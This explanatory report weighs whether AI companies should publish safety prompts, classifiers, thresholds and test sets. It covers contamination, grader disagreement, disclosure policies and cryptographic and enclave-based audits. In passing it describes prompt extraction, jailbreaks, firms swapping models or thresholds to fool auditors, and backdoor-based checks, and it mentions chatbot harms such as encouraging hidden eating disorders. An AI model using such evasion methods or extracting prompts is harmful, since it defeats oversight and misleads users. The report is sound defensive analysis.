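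The published settings also show that the six models ran under different conditions. Anthropic tested Claude with its public system prompt, which by then told Claude to be even-handed. It tested GPT-5 without a system prompt because OpenAI does not publish the one ChatGPT uses. Anthropic acknowledged that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores, so the gap between Claude's 94% and GPT-5's 89% may not exist in the versions of Claude and ChatGPT that people use.

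### What outsiders did with Anthropic's test

Outsiders have used Anthropic's material for other purposes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) ran all 1,350 pairs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader. The small model passed 82.0% of the time, compared with 66% for the much larger Llama 4 in Anthropic's results. The difference could come from the models, their instructions or the grader, so the result neither confirms nor undermines Anthropic's figure.

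Amayuelas and colleagues kept the grading method but replaced the prompts. They had three AI models grade the same 2,419 pairs of answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% even-handed. Changing only the grader therefore produced a fivefold difference in the failure rate, 14.1% against 2.8%. The third grader, Cohere's Command-A, rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two did.

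The researchers read 12 of the pairs that Gemini had failed and GPT-5.4-mini had passed, and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some, the tested model had listed the arguments it was asked for and then rebutted each one, but only for one side. GPT-5.4-mini apparently counted any substantial text as help. The three graders did agree on which topics had the most lopsided answers (gender, immigration and climate change) and on which side got more help. A finding about which topics show the most bias may therefore hold with a different grader even if the overall percentage changes.

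Anthropic had found something similar when it used GPT-5 as a second grader on 250 prompts. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, but two graders that each passed about 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was a moderate 0.55. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely noted that the issue was complex, and that the gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time, so replacing the AI with people wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

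Publishing the rubric also lets people dispute its definition of even-handedness. In the version that Amayuelas and colleagues printed, a pair of requests passes if the model declines both. A chatbot that refused to discuss politics at all could therefore score 100%, so the score needs to appear beside Anthropic's separate figure for refusals.

### Inspect and Petri

Free tools make it easier to share tests that others can run. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework for writing evaluations, in 2024. A test in Inspect consists of a dataset, a procedure for getting answers from the model and a scorer. The software saves a log of the settings, messages and scores, so a company that publishes the test and its logs gives others most of what they need to rerun it.

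Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests how models behave over long conversations. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and one AI model acts it out with the model being tested, playing the user and simulating any tools. Another model then scores the transcript. Because the first model improvises, two runs from the same description produce different conversations. Petri is therefore better for checking whether a pattern of behaviour recurs than for reproducing an exact score, and anyone who wants to examine a particular finding needs the transcript.

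Shared software doesn't make a test valid. Zhu and Chang could have made their mistake in any framework, and two companies that use Inspect can still choose different graders.

### Results with and without safeguards

A model may give few harmful answers because it lacks the knowledge to produce them or because its safeguards prevent it from doing so. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report test results both with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards estimate what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model's weights, and comparing the two sets of results shows how much protection the safeguards add.

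They illustrated this with four models that are now outdated. They first asked the models multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough to avoid refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
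| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 was much better at chemistry than Gemini, so a jailbreak that worked on both would have given an attacker more help from o1. The last column alone doesn't show this difference and would make the two models look about equally safe. The mild questions were only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, and they want government institutes to have that access.

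OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 does roughly this, reporting results before and after filtering. The results before filtering still reflect the model's trained refusals, so "without safeguards" needs a definition. Claude Fable 5's testers faced the same question. Those using the API could count a blocked prompt as a failure, which measures the product with its filters, or let Opus 4.8 answer it, which measures a combination of two models. Neither choice measures what Fable 5 could do if someone got around the filters.

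### Contamination

The main drawback of publishing a test is contamination, in which test items leak into a model's training or tuning and raise its score without making it safer in general. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on text from the web, where public test prompts soon appear in papers, code repositories and discussions. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, both released after Anthropic published its prompts. An outsider can't tell from the scores whether those prompts were in the training data.

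Removing exact copies of the prompts from the training data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a developer can train on close imitations. Harris and colleagues generated 3,240 new pairs of prompts from the 60 broad subjects and nine task types in Anthropic's release. They did this openly to study a training method, and they deliberately used politically slanted training answers. A company that wanted a better score could generate prompts the same way and train on balanced answers.

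Young's results show that guardrail models can score differently on public and new prompts. Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Of the ten models tested, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, with 91.0% classified correctly, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by just 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests contamination as a possible cause of the declines and recommends judging such models mainly by how well they handle new prompts.

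The two sets of prompts differed in how openly they stated their purpose, as well as in age. Many public prompts were blunt, such as a request for a script that hijacks a computer. Most of the new ones hid the purpose behind a plausible story, such as a supplier asking how to get into a company's database to "verify some information". A classifier that had never seen either set would probably do worse on the new prompts. Young acknowledges this and says that contamination remains unproven.

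The two sets also had different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. The paper's dataset table has an error of 100 prompts, but the counts that fit its results are 500 harmless prompts out of 1,300 in the public set and 10 out of 145 in the new one. A filter that let every prompt through would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points without any contamination.

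The paper's totals can be used to calculate how many harmful public prompts a model caught. Qwen3Guard got 1,183 public prompts right. Across both sets, it got 465 harmless prompts right, and at most 10 of those were new. It therefore caught between 718 and 728 of the 800 harmful public prompts, or about 90%. The same subtraction for other models gives the last two columns of the table.

| Model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
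|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The three best models did catch far fewer of the new harmful prompts. But Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which seems to lose 26 points, caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small decline doesn't make it a good choice either, because it caught about half of the harmful prompts whatever their source and misclassified a third of the harmless ones.

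Some of the "errors" may also be disagreements about what counts as harmful. Young's examples of new prompts include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a plea to return a purchase late because of a grandmother's death. A filter trained to spot violence and weapons could reasonably let both through. Outsiders can't check how much this affects the results because Young published only sample prompts, to avoid helping attackers. Young also left out commercial filters because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing.

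A better test for contamination would compare a model's results on public prompts with its results on new prompts of the same kind, written by the same method and with the same share of harmless items. A large gap in results would then be much harder to explain by differences in difficulty alone. Inspecting the training data would be more direct, where the developer allows it.

### Practice sets and hidden tests

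An organisation can write one large pool of prompts, publish part of it for practice and keep the rest for the official test. Developers and critics can then see what kinds of question the test contains, while the hidden prompts stay out of training data. If the organisation splits the pool at random, a model that does much better on the published prompts than on the hidden ones has probably adapted to the published ones.

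MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, used this arrangement in AILuminate, a safety benchmark it launched in December 2024. The first version had about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. Half were for practice and half were hidden. MLCommons used AI models to grade the answers and gave each system an overall grade from "poor" to "excellent".

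The top grade required fewer than 0.1% of answers to break the rules. A hidden set of 12,000 prompts is large enough to support that claim overall, since by the rule of three, zero failures would put the true rate below about 0.025%. It is too small to support the same claim for each hazard, because zero failures in about 1,000 prompts would only put the rate below about 0.3%. The grader would also have to be extremely accurate, because if it wrongly failed even 0.1% of good answers, a perfectly safe system would have a measured failure rate of 0.1%, which is the cut-off.

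People who see only the practice prompts can't check whether the hidden half are equally hard, whether their labels are right or whether the grader treats every company's model alike. They also have to trust the organiser not to show the hidden prompts to a favoured developer, which is a particular concern when AI companies belong to the consortium. The organiser could have independent reviewers inspect a random sample of the hidden prompts and judgements. It could also publish digital fingerprints of the hidden files before testing starts, then release the prompts once new ones have replaced them. Anyone could then confirm that it hadn't swapped questions after publishing the fingerprints.

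Testing a closed model also means sending the hidden prompts to the developer's servers. The developer could save them from its logs and train the next version on them, and the organiser might never know. The organiser can use fresh prompts for every round, which is expensive, or make developers promise not to keep the prompts, which is hard to enforce. It can also run the test in secure hardware that hides the prompts from the developer and the model from the tester.

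## Whether secrecy makes safety systems safer

The usual reason for keeping a safety system secret is that attackers would study whatever the company published. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons, since a prompt may be valuable to competitors and a frank list of error rates may be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

### The arguments for secrecy

An attacker who knows what a filter blocks can look for requests it allows. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, gives the example of a bank whose chatbot has hidden instructions about account actions and access rights. Anyone who obtained these instructions would learn how the safeguards worked and could write prompts to get around them. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that even knowing only whether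 a developer had hardened an image classifier could sometimes help attackers, though they did not test language-model filters.

Publishing a classifier's weights would help attackers more than publishing a description of it, because they could test attacks on their own computers. A company can limit a customer's requests and suspend the account, but it cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, the AI safety professor David Krueger warned that this could "help attackers as well as defenders" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's new safety tools*, Fortune).

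Publishing some policies may also be dangerous. A rule against explaining an obscure way to make a weapon may have to name the method, and a complete set of such rules would list the most dangerous methods. The AI Futures Project accepts this argument even though it campaigns for publication. OpenAI's public model spec has many examples about bombs, but they mostly separate harmless topics, such as the history of the Manhattan Project, from harmful ones.

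Companies argue, sometimes in court, that their prompts are trade secrets. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued its competitor Pathway Medical, alleging that a Pathway co-founder had tried to trick OpenEvidence's system into revealing its prompt. The complaint called the prompt a "proprietary and extremely valuable asset", according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. Pathway replied that putting questions to a public interface was lawful reverse engineering. OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get access, as Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports.

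OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway did not resolve whether a system prompt can be a trade secret. OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025 after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. A similar suit against Veracity Health ended in a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

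A prompt's commercial value is a reason to hide it from competitors, even if hiding it makes no one safer. The legal scholar Peter Swire separates these motives in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. The commercial loss from publication may be modest. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since 2024 and remains one of the leading AI companies. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) observe that growing transparency does not appear to have crippled the software industry, where companies once made the same commercial argument against openness about security.

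The last argument for secrecy is that disclosure invites lawsuits and bad press. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for more detailed system cards, warns that readers may treat a documented risk as evidence of negligence. This has some basis, since Jess Asato's lawyers are using xAI's published prompt against the company. But a company's legal costs don't make the public less safe, and a lawsuit over a badly designed system may lead to improvements. A better version of the argument is that if only companies that measure their failures get sued for them, others may decide not to measure theirs. The racial disparity in OpenAI's child-abuse-image classifier raises this concern about incentives.

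### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a value that the users choose and can change, needs to stay secret. Security specialists have extended this principle to computer systems, and many dismiss relying on a secret design as "security by obscurity".

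Hall and colleagues concede that obscurity can help. If a company builds the best defences it can and then hides the design, attackers have to work out the design before they can look for flaws. But relying on secrecy is dangerous, because a company that expects nobody to find a flaw has less reason to fix it, and it loses the help of outsiders who might have reported it.

*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than a design. Users can easily replace a stolen key, and they can calculate how hard a random key is to guess. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average to find the right one.

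A safety classifier has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. Replacing its secret weights does not restore security as replacing a leaked key does, because a new classifier trained on similar examples may have similar blind spots. No one can calculate how long an attacker would need to find a harmful request that the classifier allows. The threshold for blocking requests is easy to change, but with two decimal places it has only about a hundred possible values between 0 and 1, and every change affects how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

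Flaws in a classifier are also harder to repair than most software bugs. A programmer can often remove a bug completely by changing a few lines, but a classifier retrained to catch one kind of harmful request may still miss variations on it and may raise new false alarms. For this reason, some researchers cited by Hall and colleagues suggest comparing AI with biosecurity, where scientists are more cautious about publishing weaknesses that nobody can quickly fix.

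Publishing a safety test can also make it less useful even if nobody attacks the system, because developers may tune their models to the test. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in computer security, where a sound cipher works just as well once its description is public.

Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a better guide to designing a filter than to deciding what to publish. A developer should assume that attackers will learn the policy, and should build further safeguards for that case. Whether to publish the policy depends on who would learn from it and what they would learn.

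### When disclosure helps defenders

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain why programmers distrust secrecy while armies depend on it. He classified disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

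An army gains little from publishing a map of its minefields, because its own soldiers can get the map through the chain of command. Disclosure can help a widely used program more, because its developers cannot reach all its users privately and outside programmers may know how to improve it.

Secrecy works best against a first attack. Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first intruder, but later ones will walk around it if they saw him fall or heard about it. Attackers can easily try software thousands of times and share what they find, so they soon discover its hidden defenses. A hidden camera can stay secret longer because an intruder can pass it repeatedly without learning that it exists.

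When an AI safety system refuses a request, the user knows it failed and can try again. Account monitoring is harder to detect, because a user may notice nothing until the company suspends the account. Companies therefore have a stronger case for hiding the signals they monitor than for hiding the rules behind their refusals.

Swire's model requires an estimate of how much attackers learn from each attempt. Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that this is harder to estimate than Swire had allowed, and that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard to make. The same uncertainty affects any company that says secrecy gives it more time.

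In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) considered the related question of whether publishing AI research reduces misuse or encourages it. They emphasized how easily flaws can be repaired. Software companies can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. But when a researcher published a flaw in master-key locks in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building. Publishing a flaw is riskier when the repair is slow, expensive or impossible.

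Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that in a significant share of AI cases, publication would harm security more than it helped. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason applies less to a filter that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can change it for all customers at once. Their conclusion may therefore be too pessimistic about publishing a system prompt. It fits downloadable weights better, because the developer cannot update other people's copies.

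Shevlane and Dafoe also ask what attackers would have learned without the publication, and they say companies should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. Experts may not need the publication and beginners may not understand it, so it makes the most difference to people in between. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that determined attackers are likely to get past safeguards anyway, so releasing a filter that stops less determined people is worthwhile. The argument over releasing the weights of commercial filters largely depends on how many people who now fail to get past those filters would succeed if they had the weights, and nobody seems to know that number.

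Under these two models, publication looks safest when attackers can already retry easily, the company can fix flaws quickly, many other defenders would benefit, and the material would probably leak anyway. The table applies these conditions to six kinds of material.

| Material | What attackers can learn by retrying | Speed of repair | Other defenders who benefit | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
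| System prompt | Often the text itself | Fast | App developers | High |
| Policy text | Roughly where the limits are | Fast if the filter reads the policy as it runs | Other platforms | Moderate |
| Classifier weights | Some of the filter's mistakes | Slow, and impossible for downloaded copies | Small companies and researchers | Low without theft |
| Threshold | Roughly how strict the filter is | Immediate, but with side effects | Few, unless they use the same classifier | Moderate |
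| Error rates | Rough estimates, with many queries | Slow | Customers and regulators | Moderate |
| Test prompts | Little, since attackers write their own | Depends on the flaw | Other developers | Rises as more people run the test |

### What to publish and what to hold back

The case for secrecy is weakest for **system prompts**. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the applications on each platform studied revealed system prompt content. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included instructions meant to prevent leaks. Few of the leaked prompts contained anything that would help an intruder. Only 1.6% contained access secrets, such as passwords for other software, and 0.8% contained proprietary rules for resisting attacks.

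Those rare secrets should not have been in a prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) advises developers to leave out anything they would not want exposed and to enforce important rules outside the model. The bank could safely publish its chatbot's instructions if separate software checked whether each customer was allowed to move the money. A company that says its prompt is too sensitive to publish may be relying on it for protection that a prompt cannot provide.

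Policy texts are harder to extract, because customers do not normally converse with the filter that reads them. But they are fairly easy to fix if the filter reads its policy each time it runs, as OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner does. Publishing a policy also lets users object to its flaws and lets other platforms copy it if it is good.

A safety policy can contain both definitions of what is forbidden and clues for detecting it. A buyer would learn nothing new from the rule "Do not help anyone buy illegal weapons", but would learn which words to avoid from a list of the code words the company uses to recognise buyers. A company could publish the definitions and keep the clues secret, as long as it did not put a controversial definition in the secret part.

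The case for secrecy is strongest for **classifier weights**, at least when the classifier protects a live product. While the weights are secret, attackers have to practise on the company's servers, where monitoring may catch them. Publishing the weights permanently removes that advantage. Shevlane and Dafoe give a similar reason for not making detectors of AI-written text freely available: people can use them to produce text that escapes detection.

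Publishing safety systems also has large benefits for defenders. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Fortune that sharing defences may cause short-term pain but leads to robust defences in the long term, and that small companies may be unable to train a safety model themselves. OpenAI released a model related to Safety Reasoner but not Safety Reasoner itself. This seems a sensible but imperfect compromise, since attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones.

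Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws promptly, so the long-term benefit Mavroudis describes also depends on this work. They add that many AI companies' terms of service prohibit or discourage this kind of research. A company that threatens people who report weaknesses loses the main advantage of publishing its weights but still has the disadvantages.

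**Thresholds** are among the details that *Blueprints of Trust* would share only through trusted channels. The public loses little from this if the company publishes the recall and false positive rate at the threshold it uses. A parent choosing a chatbot needs to know how much harmful content gets through, and can't work that out from a cut-off of 0.62. The cut-off is more useful to a developer who runs the same classifier and has to choose a setting. Keeping it secret gives limited protection, which a company can increase by changing the threshold now and then. Swire recommends the same tactic for the pits, because what attackers have already learned may then be out of date.

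Publishing error rates usually helps attackers little. From a recall of 90%, they learn that one harmful item in ten gets through, but not which one. Narrow breakdowns are riskier to publish. If a company reports that its filter misses half of all threats in one language, people who make threats can switch to that language. Under Swire's model, secrecy is better when the defender cannot fix the weakness, because disclosure then attracts more attackers without improving the defence.

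People who speak a language that a safety system handles poorly could use another service or hire moderators if they knew about the weakness. Without public pressure, the company might never collect the missing training data. A short delay in disclosure while the company adds human reviewers would be reasonable, but indefinite secrecy would mainly protect it from criticism.

Test prompts range from harmless questions to attacks that still work. The main risk of publishing the harmless ones is that models may be trained on them, which would make the test less reliable. Publishing a working attack gives it to people who could not have written it themselves. Companies can release all or some of the harmless prompts and hold back successful attacks until they have fixed the weaknesses involved.

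### Redaction, delay and vetted access

The AI Futures Project proposes that companies black out dangerous passages in a published spec, explain what kind of material is missing and have outside experts approve the omission. The experts would confirm that the passage is what the company says it is and contains no other instructions that should worry the public. The project also praises a related arrangement in which nuclear scientists test Anthropic's models without telling the company exactly what they are looking for.

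Expert approval of redacted documents would work best for documents that change slowly, because it covers only the version the expert read. xAI's experience with Grok shows how much a company can alter overnight. The company might also choose a sympathetic expert, or black out so much that readers cannot judge the rest. Short redactions, each with its own explanation, would be harder to abuse than a single approval for a whole document.

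Delayed release suits flaws that a company can repair. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), a study of software vulnerabilities, found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. Security experts Swire interviewed for his 2001 draft said that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, which gives developers time to prepare a patch.

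Delaying publication is less useful if nobody can use the time to prepare a defense. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released the model in stages. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that holding back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that publication delays for software flaws are often only about a month, while OpenAI's lasted several months. A software company can write a patch in that time, but OpenAI had no similar way to protect readers from convincing fake text.

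Delaying the publication of system prompts would remove much of its benefit. The old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts were in use for 16 hours. If xAI had published every prompt a month late, readers could have explained the incident afterwards but could not have warned anyone in time.

Companies and researchers can also restrict sensitive material to people they have vetted. *DACE* (2026), a paper on making language models safer, describes a public archive of attack prompts that omits operational details, and a full archive for people who agree not to misuse it. The agreement gives honest researchers clear rules, but a malicious applicant can sign it too, so the protection depends on how carefully someone checks applicants.

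Secrecy also becomes harder to maintain as more people receive the material. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten people and 63% for a hundred. A working attack can therefore stay secret for a while if it is shared with a few specialists, but probably not if it is shared with every business that uses a filter. The public also has to trust the recipients, as it does with confidential audits.

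### When outsiders find a flaw

Outsiders who find a weakness in a safety system must also decide whether to keep it secret. Computer security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Publication warns users and puts pressure on the developer to act.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the nonprofit AI evaluator adopted in August 2026, applies this practice only to flaws that count as security vulnerabilities. Such a flaw must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also give malicious people meaningful help in causing near-term harm and have a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days if the system is public. The two can agree to a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort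 to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

Transluce has separate rules for behavioural flaws, which cover most problems with model behaviour and safeguards, including flattery, manipulation, poor responses to mental health problems, and the sexual grooming of minors. Under these rules, it decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public.

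The distinction is useful because the two kinds of flaw endanger people in different ways. Immediately publishing a single prompt that defeats all of a chatbot's safeguards would help people who want to misuse it. But no attacker is involved when a chatbot encourages teenagers to hide an eating disorder from their parents, and families benefit from knowing about that flaw at once.

Some flaws fit neither set of rules well. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any harmful request, as security vulnerabilities. But its definition of a vulnerability requires a feasible fix, and some jailbreaks may not have one. Withholding those for sixty days would achieve little, and publishing them could still be dangerous. In such cases, an exception lets Transluce withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good. Another exception lets it hold back some attack prompts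 to check later whether the developer has fixed the general weakness or only blocked the published examples.

Transluce may also skip the advance notice if a developer has a pattern of retaliating against researchers or does not promise legal protection for those who report flaws in good faith. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers fairly. But when Transluce signs a nondisclosure agreement in return for privileged access, the agreement may override the usual rules, so evaluators with that access may be less free to publish what they find.

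## Proving that the published system is the one that runs

A company that publishes a prompt, a filter or a test result may be running a different system from the one it published or tested. Sometimes this is an accident, as xAI said of the instructions missing from Grok's public files. But South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that better models may cost more to run, which gives a provider a reason to advertise a better model and serve a cheaper one.

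Voting machines have had the same problem. Many American jurisdictions allow only certified software in polling places, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) reports that pressure to add features or fix bugs has often led to the use of updated, uncertified versions. The certificates then accurately described software that was no longer in use.

### Manipulated audits

Researchers use "fairwashing" to mean making an unfair system look fair. Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of men and 50% of women with similar finances. If the lender can recognise an auditor's queries, perhaps by the account they come from, it can send them to a second model that treats men and women alike. The auditor then sees only the second model's answers, however many queries it sends from that account. An AI company could do the same with a safety filter by applying a strict threshold to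 known testers and a looser one to paying customers.

Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and unpublished questions. They can also compare answers that real customers received with the official audit's answers to the same questions. Looking for signs of manipulation within the audit's own answers is less promising, because in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, detectors that saw only yes-or-no answers could not tell swapped answers from honest ones.

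### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

To detect a substitution statistically, a tester needs answers from the genuine model for comparison. Those are easy to get if a cloud company hosts an open-weight model, because the tester can download the weights and run them. For a closed model, the tester usually has only answers collected earlier from the same API, and can't be sure those came from the model the company tested.

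Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to a borderline question with probability *p*₀ and the cheaper one with probability *p*₁. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation and a 5% risk of missing a real swap needs to ask the question about *n* times:

*n* ≈ [1.645 × (√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

If the probabilities are 60% and 50%, *n* is about 265. But if the provider sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, the share of "yes" answers falls from 60% to 59%, and the tester needs about 26,000 repetitions, because a difference one-tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many queries. Combining many different questions would make the test more efficient, but a provider could still hide a swap by swapping models rarely or choosing a substitute that answers similarly.

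A statistical difference doesn't prove that the provider cheated, because a new system prompt or filter can change the answers even when the model stays the same. Companies also make some substitutions openly, as Anthropic did when it had an older model answer the prompts that Claude Fable 5's filters flagged.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods for getting more evidence from the provider or the training process. With SVIP, the provider must return some of the model's internal values with each answer, and the customer uses specially designed tasks to check that those values came from the right model. VTUNE is for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model on their data. The customer plants a backdoor in the data and later checks whether the model learned it. This catches a provider that skipped the training entirely, but not one that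 did part of it or trained the model badly.

### Why source code is not enough

Kroll and colleagues argued that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to make computer systems accountable when they make decisions about people, such as whom to audit for taxes or give a visa. They were challenging the view, then dominant among legal scholars, that transparency would make these systems accountable.

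Publishing code is often insufficient because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software used across the internet, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because the code contains the method of learning and the rule that decides each case is in the learned weights. Even someone who understands a published rule can't tell from it whether an agency applied that rule in their own case.

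Disclosure is often unnecessary because an organisation can prove some facts about a system without revealing it. Kroll and colleagues wanted organisations to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they applied the same rules to everyone and fixed them before knowing whom the rules would affect. For an AI company, this would mean proving that it used the same filter and threshold for an auditor as for everyone else, which it could do while keeping both secret.

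### Committing to a prompt

The technical tool that requires the fewest resources is a cryptographic commitment, which lets a developer commit to a file's contents without revealing them. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one.

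Suppose a chatbot company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its system prompt every day. On 1 March it adds a long random number to the prompt, hashes the two together and publishes the hash somewhere it can't later edit, such as a newspaper. It keeps the prompt and the number secret. In June an auditor investigating a complaint about the chatbot's answers on 1 March asks for both, hashes them and compares the result with the published hash.

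The random number prevents people from checking guesses about the prompt against the hash. Without it, someone who knew most of the prompt and suspected that the company had added one of a thousand possible sentences could hash all thousand versions and look for a match.

If the hashes match, the auditor knows that the company had exactly this text on 1 March and didn't rewrite it after the complaint. If the company uses the same random number every day, the hash changes only when the prompt does, so the public can see the dates of the changes without seeing the prompt. A new random number each day would hide those dates.

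The match doesn't prove that the chatbot used the prompt. The company could have hashed a harmless prompt every day while running another, or left out text that other software added. It could also have used the hashed prompt for most customers and a different one for the rest. A prompt that ran for 16 hours, as Grok's old instructions did in July 2025, could start and finish between two daily postings.

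The company might also refuse to reveal the prompt or say it has lost the random number. Kroll and colleagues point out that observers would then know the company had misbehaved, but not how. They suggest that an oversight authority could punish the company and assume the worst about the missing file, much as American courts can when someone deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

Even so, daily commitments would make lying riskier. A dishonest company would have to prepare its false prompt in advance, and a whistleblower with a copy of the real one could later expose the lie. Publishing a hash takes almost no effort, so even companies that consider their prompts too sensitive to publish have little excuse for not committing to them this way.

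### Running the audit in secure hardware

A company needs an attestation to show that a particular system ran. An attestation is technical evidence that identifies the software or model that produced a result. Some processors can provide one through a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of encrypted memory that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit for a developer who wants to hide its model's weights and an auditor who wants to hide the test questions, when neither trusts the other.

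1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement containing the key and a measurement of the software, which works like a hash. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the measurement with that of the public image.
3. The developer encrypts the model's weights with the enclave's key and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the code and questions. Neither can read the other's files.
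4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result. The hardware signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave hashes the weights it has loaded and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the customer's prompt, the model and the audit result.

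The last step rules out a substitution. If the company ran only the audit in an enclave and served its customers from ordinary computers, the log would prove that a model with the reported score exists, but not that anyone is using it.

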